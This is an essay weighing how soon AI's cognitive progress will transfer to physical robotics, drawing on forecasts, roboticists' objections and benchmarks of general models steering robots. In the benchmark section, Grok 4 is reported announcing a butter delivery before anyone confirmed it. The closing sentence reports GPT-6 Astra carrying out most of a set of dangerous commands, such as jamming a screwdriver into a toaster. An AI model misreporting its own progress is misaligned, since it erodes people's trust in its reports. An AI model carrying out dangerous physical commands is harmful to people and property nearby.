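If testing takes 60 per cent of the cycle, unlimited thinking speed makes the cycle only 1.67 times faster, and a ten-year programme still takes six years. If testing takes 20 per cent, the cycle becomes 5 times faster and the programme takes two years. In the 60 per cent case, AI that thinks ten times faster than people already gives a speed-up of 1.56, so infinitely fast AI is only slightly better.

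These percentages are illustrative, and the true share varies a lot within robotics. It may be small for software that engineers can test mostly in simulation, and large for a finger joint that has to last a million bends.

The calculation also treats the testing time as fixed, and there are at least three ways to shorten it.

One way to speed up physical testing is to run tests in parallel. Ten robots can try ten grippers in the time one robot takes to try one, if no test depends on another's result. This costs more, and the results don't always justify the expense. Google once had a room of robot arms practising tasks around the clock, but closed it. Testing more copies of a part also doesn't shorten a month-long wear test.

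Better simulation would replace some physical trials. A commenter under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* observes that building an accurate simulator takes mainly programming and physics, so AI with uneven abilities could help long before AGI. This may be the most direct route from logical to physical ability, because today's models are strong in both subjects. They would still need real measurements to check the simulator against. Inference Magazine expects simulated worlds to be more useful for planning and coarse movements than for fine finger control, where robots most need help.

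Researchers can also learn more from each trial. In Koetsier's podcast episode *Teaching robots like humans*, Edward Johns of Imperial College London discusses a robot that learned 1,000 tasks in 24 hours. His team splits each task into reaching for an object and interacting with it, and trains with single demonstrations rather than huge datasets. The number of tasks doesn't measure how reliably the robot performs them, but the result shows that a better algorithm can replace a lot of physical practice. People found this algorithm, and automated researchers might find others faster.

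The three savings multiply. A 100-day cycle might consist of 40 days of thinking, 50 days of ordinary trials and a 10-day wear test. If AI makes the thinking instant, and parallel testing, simulation and better-chosen trials each halve the time spent on ordinary trials, those 50 days fall to 6.25. The cycle then takes about 16 days, most of which is the wear test. That is roughly six times faster, compared with 1.67 times faster from instant thinking alone.

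So physical testing limits the research argument but doesn't defeat it. Whether the lag is short depends on how much ordinary progress robots still need, which the calculation can't determine. With a sixfold speed-up, ten years of progress at the normal pace would take about twenty months, but sixty years' worth would still take a decade.

Another commenter under the Inference Magazine essay doubts that the speed-up would be immediate. At first, robots would be too few and not good enough to replace people in most work, so people would have to build the factories and carry out the experiments. Better robots would only gradually speed up the research that improves them. The commenter expects a substantial delay before this loop could run without people, since factories and power plants take years to build.

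### Where the money would go

When one input to production becomes nearly free, the inputs used with it limit output. A building firm with unlimited free architects still needs bricklayers, and would pay a lot for a machine that lays bricks well. The incentive argument applies this reasoning to the whole economy.

Binder's example is a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It saves about $5,000 over a 168-hour week, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The example leaves out electricity, repairs and the cost of the AI, but the margin for error is wide. A robot that worked at half a person's speed and stood idle half the time would pay for itself in about 24 weeks, which is still an excellent investment. However, the calculation assumes that the robot can do the job.

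Binder predicts that "capital would flood in" if AGI were developed. Investors would outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first, and factories might well hire more people. He expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years, while total economic output would take several years to double.

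Some of this investment has already started without AGI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that investors and executives saw robot software as an opportunity comparable to generative AI. One company, Skild, wants to build a single "brain" for any robot and cut costs about tenfold. The main obstacle, according to Fortune, is that no data on physical movement is equivalent to the internet's text. Companies can pay for recordings of people at work, but those take time to make.

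Robots may spread slowly even when the market for them is large. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls visiting Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots were not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that maintenance still needed people and that the margins were thin. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the incentive is much stronger in chip manufacturing, where AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Both may be right about their own examples, since a robot that delivers lunch competes with a cheap courier, while one that helps to open a chip factory sooner relieves a shortage that holds back a whole industry.

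This suggests that robots would spread first through the industries that make more robots and chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* uses American data on occupations to estimate what work these industries need. More than half of the tasks would either disappear or suit a remote worker. Another 6 per cent involve operating machines such as cars and cranes, 8 per cent involve inspecting and measuring, and 33 per cent require movement and dexterity. Half of that manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can rearrange the job to suit the machine. The essay guesses that if AGI arrived today, robots would still be unable to do a few per cent of tasks, mainly those that involve handling loose cables or working by feel where nobody can see.

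People could do the few per cent of tasks that machines cannot. Binder argues that if one task in twenty still needs a person, output could grow twentyfold before the industry needed more workers, because the people freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one.

This is a good argument that tasks that are hard to automate wouldn't stop robots from multiplying, but the forecast is broader. The calculation leaves out waiters, nurses and childminders, because an economy that only makes machines doesn't need them, while the forecast also covers much of the work in homes and hospitals. Some of the automation in industry would also come from simplifying the surroundings rather than from more skilful robots. Robots could therefore run most of heavy industry while still being unable to work in a family kitchen.

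### Later and slower, but still fast

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar bring these arguments together in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect physical automation to start later than cognitive automation and to go more slowly at first. They think cognitive tasks will come first because the important ones, such as AI research, vary less than physical tasks. There is also far more data on how people do cognitive tasks, such as documents and meeting notes, and the work takes place entirely inside computers, without real-world friction.

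They give two reasons for the slower pace. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, whereas they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. Robots also take longer to copy. Once a company has trained a new AI model, it can immediately run millions of copies, but it would need years to manufacture millions of copies of a perfect humanoid robot.

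Davidson and Hadshar still expect the process to become very fast, because robots can eventually build the factories that build more robots. They tentatively estimate that robots could at first double their number in about a year. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill claim that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason, suggested by Binder's work, is that software improves through new ideas, which may become harder to find, while an economy that can manufacture its own workers grows just by making more of them.

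Davidson and Hadshar divide this growth into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which needs no new robots. Then robots run factories without people. Finally, extremely small machines take over construction.

### People directed by AI

In this first stage, a manual worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone. The AI would watch the job and give advice, such as which valve to close next. It would also use recordings from a whole factory to find wasted steps, and coordinate hundreds of people on a complicated project by adjusting the plan whenever one of them fell behind. Since this depends only on cognitive progress, it could spread fairly quickly if workers and regulators accepted it.

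Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought estimate that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Better advice might double what each worker produces, because the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better organisation might triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could move into manual work, doubling the manual workforce. The three factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

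The estimate is probably too high. The first two factors overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they have better workers. They often have better machines as well, and advice through an earpiece can't supply those. Twice as many workers produce twice as much only if they also have twice the tools and materials. If each factor were 1.5, the total gain would be about 3.4. That would still be a very large change for an economy that hadn't yet automated much manual work, but the result depends heavily on guesses.

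AI could shorten the lag by directing people in physical testing. An automated researcher without good robots could send instructions to thousands of human technicians, who would assemble prototypes and run experiments in parallel. Cameras worn by the technicians would record skilled manual work, which might help train robots later. But directing people this way could also weaken the incentive to build robots, because a worker who produces several times as much with AI instructions through an earpiece is harder for a robot to undercut on cost.

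This stage could also last a long time. Lee agrees that AI could in theory direct a whole society of people wearing cameras and earpieces, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. He thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could affordably do everything people do. Cheap machine thinking could therefore transform manual work while people still did most of it.

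## The cases for a longer delay and for no fixed order

People who expect a long lag mostly accept that machines have become very good at logic, but they doubt that this will help them much in using hands and legs. Arvind Narayanan doubts that anyone can predict which skills AI will acquire next. Like the long-lag forecasters, he is sceptical of quick change, but his doubt also applies to their prediction that robots will take decades.

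### What a camera misses

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to do manual jobs as well as people do, and for less money, within decades. Brooks has built robots since the 1970s, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He also has a commercial stake in the dispute, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers if humanoids will soon take most jobs.

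At the time, the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots largely on videos of people doing chores. They hoped to repeat what had worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language, where developers collected huge numbers of examples and let a neural network find the patterns. Brooks thinks this worked only because engineers had first put the raw signals into a form that kept the important information. Speech software cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separates the frequencies in each one. These methods come from telephone engineers, who needed to know how much of a voice they could discard before listeners stopped understanding it. Image networks have a built-in structure that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, an idea from research on the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which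 people invented to carry words across distance and time.

Engineers can't yet record everything a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else, so they don't know which parts of the signal a robot needs.

Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see the matches and feel the rest of her hand, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Video doesn't capture what they detect, such as the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

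A commenter on the essay who researches robot hands drew a different lesson from the matches. The woman had relied on touch all her life but took only about 20 seconds to find a way to manage without it, and he expected her to become about as good as before with practice. His own group has built a hand from yielding materials that handles objects robustly without sensors. Another commenter mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that people with no sense of touch can't reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking, and that many factory workers routinely do similar tasks.

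The exchange suggests that touch is essential for some tasks, especially those done out of sight, but only helpful for many others.

Language models are a good precedent for people who expect a short lag. Most researchers once thought a machine would need some experience of the world before it could use language well, and Brooks admits that language models surprised him too. Perhaps enough video could make up for missing touch in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because a language model trains on text and produces text, while a robot that trains on video has to produce forces that the video never showed.

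Brooks's evidence also supports a narrower conclusion than his title. He told one commenter that he was arguing only against relying entirely on vision from ordinary cameras. He approves of a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a glove with a robot hand fixed to it. The wearer controls the robot's fingers and feels some of the force on its joints, while touch sensors in the robot hand record each contact. If devices like this work well, the objection to video no longer matters much. Brooks also estimated that a profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, but he based that on a separate rule of thumb about how long robots take to get from the laboratory to customers.

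### Large robots that fall over

Brooks's other objection is that full-sized walking robots are dangerous. Human legs are springy and can almost walk by themselves, and their tendons store energy from one step for the next. Most humanoids are stiff and stay upright by using strong motors to counter every wobble. When a correction fails, the energy from the motors is still in the legs, which swing and hit whatever is nearby. Switching off the motors at that point is too late because the limbs are already moving.

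Small humanoids seem safe mainly because they are light. Doubling every length in a robot's design multiplies its mass by eight (2³), and Brooks concludes that the robot then takes eight times as much energy to move. That figure underestimates the energy released in a fall, which is proportional to mass times height. Because the height also doubles, the larger robot hits the ground with sixteen times the energy. Lighter materials would reduce this energy, but probably not by enough to make the robot harmless. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot, and he doesn't expect anyone to certify such robots for spaces shared with people until somebody invents a much safer design.

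One commenter, who appears to work for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, replied that walking robots can work behind barriers for now. The commenter gave 24 months, or around autumn 2027, as a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely work outside the barriers in an industrial setting. Brooks responded skeptically to that estimate.

Wheels are a simpler answer to the danger of falling. Brooks himself expects plenty of "humanoids" within fifteen years, many with wheels, simple grippers and one or three arms. Wheeled robots wouldn't manage stairs or a cluttered floor, but most factories, shops and hospitals have level floors and lifts. So the danger of falling is a good reason to expect few walking robots in homes soon, but only a weak reason to expect physical capability as a whole to lag for long.

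### Whether methods for language suit movement

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more basic objection, which is that approaches that succeeded for language don't work for robotics. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports his claim at Davos in January that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to give the robots enough intelligence for useful work. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics thinks the idea that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed. He estimates that it will be ten years before robots do useful work in homes, even though his company sells robots.

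LeCun criticizes vision-language-action models (VLAs) as well as chatbots, according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of the Davos talk. He had left Meta and was launching a company to pursue a different approach, so he has a stake in being right.

A language model chooses each piece of text from a fixed list of roughly 50,000, and one odd choice rarely ruins a paragraph. But a robot's movements vary continuously, and a bad one can break a plate that the rest of the job depends on. Brooks adds that robot policies usually turn the current sensor readings directly into the next movement, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Robots may therefore need to learn plans as well as reactions, and nobody has settled how to teach both.

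Newsroom America reports that the best VLAs can do complicated tasks they have practised, but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model seemed to be an exception when it nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on that task. The company later found small amounts of relevant training data that might explain this. The result is therefore weak evidence of generalisation, although a robot that could learn from so few examples would still be very useful.

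Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, is much more optimistic in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. He thinks general AI models can already do the planning, so once a robot can do short dexterous tasks reliably, it can combine them into complex jobs. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. The same article reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did not design for robots, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. Gajewski's argument is reasonable about planning, but it assumes reliable dexterity, and LeCun and Hurst doubt that current methods will achieve that.

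### How many problems remain

Steve Newman, on his blog Second Thoughts, lists the technical problems that developers must solve before robots can replace manual workers. He suggests checking demonstration videos against the list.

Some of the problems are in the robot's body. No robot hand matches a human one in flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability at once. Companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but those sensors can't stand heavy use. Stronger motors also drain the battery faster and produce more heat, and a human-sized robot already gives off about twice as much heat as a person.

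Perception and control are difficult too. A robot has to pick out one object in a crowded cupboard, work out where to grasp it, and react at once if a piece of cloth shifts. It needs judgement to plan a job such as plumbing a bathroom, change the plan when a bolt sticks, and work alongside people who keep moving things. Newman also asks whether a nursing robot could tell if a resident's odd step is normal for them or the start of a fall.

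Finally, a robot has to be fast enough to be worth its cost and safe when something goes wrong. A self-driving car in trouble can usually pull over or brake, but a robot that suddenly freezes might leave a pan on the stove or trip the person it was helping.

The lag could be short even if the list of problems is long. Suppose there are ten problems, each with an 80 per cent chance of being solved within five years. If the chances are independent, the chance of solving all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. But if six of them involve perception and judgement, and a single advance in general AI with the same 80 per cent chance would solve all six, the chance of solving all ten rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Forecasters who predict a short lag expect roughly this kind of advance, and Newman agrees that language models are making great progress in reasoning and common sense. Many jobs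 also require solving only some of the problems. For example, a robot can sort parcels at a bench without being able to climb stairs.

Most roboticists still seem to expect a fairly long wait. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), which draws on interviews with many of them, concludes that overcoming the obstacles will take many years, possibly decades. According to Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, thousands of engineers at a robotics conference in China voted on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. The vast majority voted no, and that majority grew after a debate. But replacing most workers is a much higher standard than being able to do their jobs, so someone who expects a short delay could also have voted no.

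A roboticist quoted in ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* thinks that even a perfect general-purpose robot brain would be only about a fifth of the way to having any real impact. Brooks wrote in 2026 that technologies that reshaped the economy, such as domestic electricity and shipping containers, each took more than fifty years of large-scale use to do so. Both arguments concern use at scale, so they could be correct even if robots matched human hands next year. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* takes the opposite view of the technology, arguing that workable humanoids are not far off, but concedes that robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet.

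### A paradox that nobody has tested

In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan challenges Moravec's paradox itself. Testing it would require taking a fair sample of tasks, measuring how hard each one is for people and for AI, and comparing the two. Narayanan found that nobody had done this.

Researchers draw on examples they find interesting. Tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses, are too dull to mention. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or share prices, attract little serious work because progress is unlikely. The remaining examples are mostly easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse, which is why they look like a paradox.

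A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. Researchers notice all 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 10 that are easy for both and 10 that are hard for both. Among the tasks they notice, the correlation is (10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110), or about −0.82, so they would see a strong paradox even though the correlation across all 400 tasks is zero.

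This criticism weakens the paradox as a general law more than it weakens the forecast. The forecast is about physical work, and most physical work consists of jobs people already do for pay. AI researchers didn't choose those jobs for being interesting, and robots still can't do most of the tasks involved in ordinary workplaces.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a single skill. Machines reason well in closed domains, such as chess, where the rules are complete. They do worse in open ones, such as law, partly because there is no accurate way to grade millions of practice arguments. The machine-checked proofs of autumn 2026 fit this view. If whether a domain is closed or open matters more than whether the work is mental or physical, the expected order no longer holds. Car factories had welding robots decades before any software could draft a contract, and robots might run warehouses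 before AI can run a law firm.

He warns against taking comfort from how hard robotics has been. Researchers used to give computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox, until performance at recognising objects jumped in about 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind the jump were from the 1980s, but it came only after researchers began running neural networks on graphics chips. A forecaster who had extended the slow progress of the previous twenty years would have been badly wrong.

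People who expect a short lag can accept nearly all of this. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's reasons for expecting cognitive work to come first, for instance, don't depend on the paradox. The vision example even helps the case for a short lag, because it shows that a field can make little progress for decades and then advance quickly. But it doesn't make a short lag likely, since the breakthrough could still be thirty years away.

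Narayanan isn't very worried about the uncertainty, because he expects new technology to spread slowly whenever it arrives. Electric power took forty years to replace steam in factories, and Waymo started testing self-driving cars on public roads more than fifteen years ago. The short-lag side has a better answer here, which is that factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to benefit from electric motors, while humanoids are meant to fit into workplaces as they are. This holds only if humanoids become good enough to need no rearranging.

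### Why logic came first

Machines learned to prove theorems before they could reliably load a dishwasher. Whether or not this reflects a general law, different explanations of it imply different delays between mastering logic and mastering the physical world.

Erdil has reworked Moravec's evolutionary explanation. The human genome holds a few hundred megabytes of information, but storing the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 million megabytes. Evolution could therefore only shape how the brain learns, not encode skills in it directly. Erdil thinks it did this best for skills that are both very old and important for survival, such as seeing and moving. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as one Nvidia H100 chip, for a total of 10²³ to 10²⁵ by the age of thirty. The leading AI systems already use at least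 that much computation and far more data. They still perceive and move less well than people, so the brain must have better algorithms for these skills.

If Erdil is right, faster chips alone won't close the gap, which undermines Moravec's forty-year estimate. Somebody would have to discover better algorithms or compensate with more data. The lag could last decades, but it could be short if automated researchers are good at finding algorithms.

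Erdil also derives a rough way to predict the order. Evolution has brought almost everyone to a similar standard in the oldest skills, so AI should sooner automate tasks where people differ widely after the same amount of training. In December 2024 he expected mathematics, software engineering and composing music to be automated before car repair, plumbing and surgery. So far he looks right about mathematics and partly right about software. But explanations based on data or checkable answers would have led to the same two predictions, so these successes don't show that evolution explains the order.

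Running does not fit the evolutionary explanation well. It is much older than using tools, and healthy people differ far less at it than at mathematics. Yet Understanding AI reports that a robot at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. A year earlier, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds. In the same article, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence says that picking up a can of Coke can be very difficult for a robot. A flat track is the easiest place to run, though, and results on a mountain path might have fit Erdil's theory better.

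Checkable answers explain the sprint more easily. A computer can score a run by its time and whether the robot fell, and practice in simulation already works well for leg movement. By this account, a physical task becomes easier to automate once someone builds a good simulator or an automatic check for it. Parcel sorting could be automated early because a scanner can confirm where each parcel went, while washing and dressing a frail person could be automated very late. Many office jobs also lack a clear check, so some manual jobs might be automated before them.

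If the lag comes mainly from a shortage of recorded movement, its length depends largely on money. ChinaTalk met a Chinese company, Maniformer, that pays people about $12 for each usable hour of housework they record with its grippers. It was founded in February 2026 and had collected more than a million hours of data by the autumn. At $12 an hour, a million hours costs about $12 million, which is tiny compared with what AI companies spend on computing. The lag should be short if more recordings like these are enough, but Hurst thinks they won't be.

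Tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words, is another possible obstacle, but on its own it should cause only a short lag. People can't explain how they recognise a cat or form a natural sentence, yet neural networks learned to do both from examples. Teleoperation recordings give robots similar examples of physical skills. Brooks's argument about touch still applies to whatever the recordings leave out. A company could test that argument fairly directly by training identical robots on the same chores, some with touch data and some without.

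## Whether general AI models can control robots

Since late 2025, many researchers have connected general AI models to robots and counted how often the models finish a job, which directly tests whether logical ability carries over to physical work. The results vary greatly, even for the same model, and much of the variation comes from the control interface, the software the model uses to command the robot. With a low-level interface, the model sets the force of each motor many times a second, while with a high-level one it gives an order such as "go to the kitchen" and other software works the legs or wheels.

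### Delivering butter

In October 2025 the leading models could not reliably run a simple errand with a robot, even through an easy interface. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) gave six models a small wheeled robot without arms and asked them to deliver butter to someone in an office. The models chose from commands such as driving a set distance, taking a photograph or going to a point on a map. Each model attempted the whole errand five times and each of five separate parts of it five times, for 30 runs per model. A run counted only if the robot met every requirement in time.

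The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of its 30 runs, or 40 per cent. Three people who steered the robot with the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand, averaged 95 per cent. The piloting argument depends on this comparison, and at that date people were far better pilots. GPT-5 scored 30 per cent, a few months after another OpenAI model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems.

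Few of these failures were due to poor dexterity. No model detected that the person waiting for the butter had moved. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, then left for its charger six seconds later, before anyone could confirm taking it. Claude Opus 4.1 turned too far while inspecting a bag, tried to turn back, lost track of its position and abandoned the task. A version of Gemini that Google had adapted for robots scored 27 per cent, so the extra training didn't obviously help. Five runs per task are too few to rank the models, but the gap between them and the human operators is much too large to be chance.

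### Results by control interface

The most systematic study of control interfaces is Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). It tested twelve models in July 2026 on several robots, mostly simulated, and let them command the robots in different ways.

The models did worst when they controlled legs directly. A legged robot needs roughly 83 commands a second to keep its balance, and the models produced 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulation while the model chose each command, to see what it could do if speed didn't matter. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor, whether it set the motor forces itself, wrote a program to do it or trained a small neural network for the job.

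A model that is too slow to react to a robot's movements can write a program that reacts for it. Several models wrote programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. But when the robot could start on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

An arm bolted to a table can't fall over, so slowness matters less. Each model made 200 attempts across 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. It received camera images and force readings and chose where the gripper should move next. The models succeeded in 0 to 5.5 per cent of attempts, and the best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 11 times. The newer models do better when partial progress is counted, since they reached and gripped the right object more often than older models before something went wrong.

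In the last arrangement, the general model supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA). MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the general model accepted, changed or replaced it. All the general models did far better this way than alone, but worse than MolmoAct did without a supervisor. MolmoAct alone scored 86 per cent, according to the newsletter Understanding Robots. Mythos Preview, the best model at direct control, overruled MolmoAct too often. Supervision helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed alone, and Mythos Preview completed a fair share of these.

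The study also gave the models more time to reason, which made little difference in most of the tests. If the models had mainly lacked logic, more reasoning should have helped. They did better with a cursor that they could move over the camera image to read off which object was at a point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent. So the model often seems to have had a suitable plan but lacked the precise locations of objects.

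The few trials on a real four-legged robot fit this too. No model got it to complete a lap of the office corridors. In one run, Opus 4.6 detected a small bin, judged it to be out of the way, and steered the robot into it. The robot dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after the Anthropic study, and the model's skill at controlling robots surprised roboticists. Robocurve, an evaluation company, tests models by having them use a real robot to put a block into a bowl. Its co-founder told Understanding Robots that Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5 per cent of the time and Astra 95 per cent.

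Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the largest detailed test in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. They ran Astra 50 times on each of the 42 tasks in RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. For each movement, Astra used pictures from three cameras to choose where the grippers should go, and ordinary software calculated how to bend the joints. Astra completed the task in 22.5 per cent of the 2,100 attempts. With partial credit, it scored 29 out of 100.

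That score beat all 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. It's still low, which shows how poorly the specialised policies did. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed under 1 per cent with the same interface, so the interface alone can't explain Astra's result.

The table gives success rates in per cent for Astra and the next two entries, both specialised policies.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
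|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Long tasks | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 7.3 |
| Open-ended | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |

Understanding Robots pointed out that Astra's first place depended on the choice of tasks. Without the open-ended category, DM0.5 would average 23.7 per cent and Astra 20.4. Astra also had some help from its instructions, which described each task and its scoring stages. The specialised policies never received these descriptions. RoboDojo has since moved models like Astra to a separate ranking.

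The results on individual tasks are more informative than the average. Astra arranged number tiles to form the largest possible number in 60 per cent of attempts, while no specialised policy reached 5 per cent. It solved an equation with tiles in 40 per cent of attempts, and no specialised policy ever did. But Astra never succeeded at noughts and crosses, while the best specialised policy succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Astra can prove research-level theorems, so it certainly knows how to play noughts and crosses and almost certainly failed at placing the pieces. On a mahjong task, Zhang and colleagues saw Astra pick out the correct tile, yet it completed none of its 50 attempts, while GalaxeaVLA completed 90 per cent.

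### Comparisons with specialised models

RoboLab-120 is a set of 120 simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions given in words. Nvidia researchers tested Astra on these tasks without training it on robot data. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), Astra completed 74.8 per cent of the tasks when it worked as an agent in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 66.3 per cent when it chose each movement in turn. The best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0 per cent, though Nvidia did not rerun that model alongside Astra.

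*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a separate run on the same tasks, in which Astra succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time in one set-up and 69.2 per cent in the other. Astra has therefore outperformed the best specialised model in a second test, but its lead could be anywhere from 6 to 24 percentage points.

It is less clear how far a lead in simulation carries over to real robots. NVIDIA reports that models rank in much the same order on RoboLab as on a benchmark that uses real robots. But it compared specialised models before Astra's release, so the finding may not hold for a general model that takes many seconds to make each decision.

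Specialised models did better on another simulated benchmark. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) compares Astra with eight robot policies in scenes with changed objects, backgrounds or instructions, or a mixture. The best policy completed 52.5 per cent of the tasks with changed objects, and Astra completed 44.2 per cent. The gap was wider with changed instructions, where the scores were 60.0 and 44.6 per cent. Astra came first only on the mixture, with 46.2 per cent against 44.6.

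The difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from training. RoboLab accepts policies trained only on recordings from real robots, so its simulated scenes can be quite new to them. The eight policies on EBench had received further training, presumably on similar tasks. Astra had no robot training for either test. A general model therefore seems most valuable where nobody has prepared a specialised one.

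The two kinds of model can also work together. On EBench, Astra combined with one of the stronger policies, InternW0-Δ, did better than either model alone in all four conditions, scoring 53.1 per cent on the mixture. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports a similar result from pairing Astra with the VLA π0.5, with a score of 48 per cent on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Astra corrected the choice of target and moved the arm into a good starting position, and π0.5 then made the movement. The EBench result is a clear change from July, when general models made a competent VLA worse by supervising it, although the tests and the VLA were different.

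These specialised models may not be the best. According to Understanding Robots, American robotics companies mostly keep their leading models private, and almost no independent tests of them exist. When a general model is said to beat "the best specialised model", that usually means the best one on a public leaderboard.

### Speed, cost and the effect of better software

Astra is slow. In one test, the Galbot Team paused a simulated robot while Astra decided how it should move. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 decisions averaging almost 40 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. In Nvidia's test, each decision took about 19 seconds, while specialised models needed only milliseconds.

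It is also expensive. In Nvidia's test, each success cost about $1.96 when Astra chose one movement at a time and $36.40 when it worked as an agent, according to unwire.hk. If those figures are total spending divided by successes, 100 attempts cost about $130 the first way and $2,720 the second, and the agent's 8.5 extra successes cost about $305 each. Retrying the cheaper method would be a better use of the money whenever the robot can detect that it failed and hasn't broken anything.

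Much of this expense comes from the interface. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and used $164 of computing per attempt. Robocurve then used Codex to develop new tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without reasoning between them. With the same model and the same limit on calls to it, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of 4 minutes and at a cost of about $13 per attempt.

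Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* recommends calculating the range of true success rates that are consistent with a result. By this method, 10 successes in 10 attempts could come from a true rate as low as 69 per cent, and 5 in 10 from a rate anywhere between 19 and 81 per cent. Still, if the new controls had made no difference, a gap this large between the two sets of attempts would occur only about 3 times in 100. The savings in time and money are also too large to dismiss.

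Researchers rarely run more trials on real robots because somebody usually has to reset the scene after each one. Understanding Robots reports that the start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials with six robots. Zhang and colleagues used simulation for their main comparison partly because Astra's movements had damaged equipment. Astra can still do quite a lot with real robot arms. In another Robocurve test, it completed 62 per cent of a set of dangerous commands, such as jamming a screwdriver into a toaster (Leong, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*).

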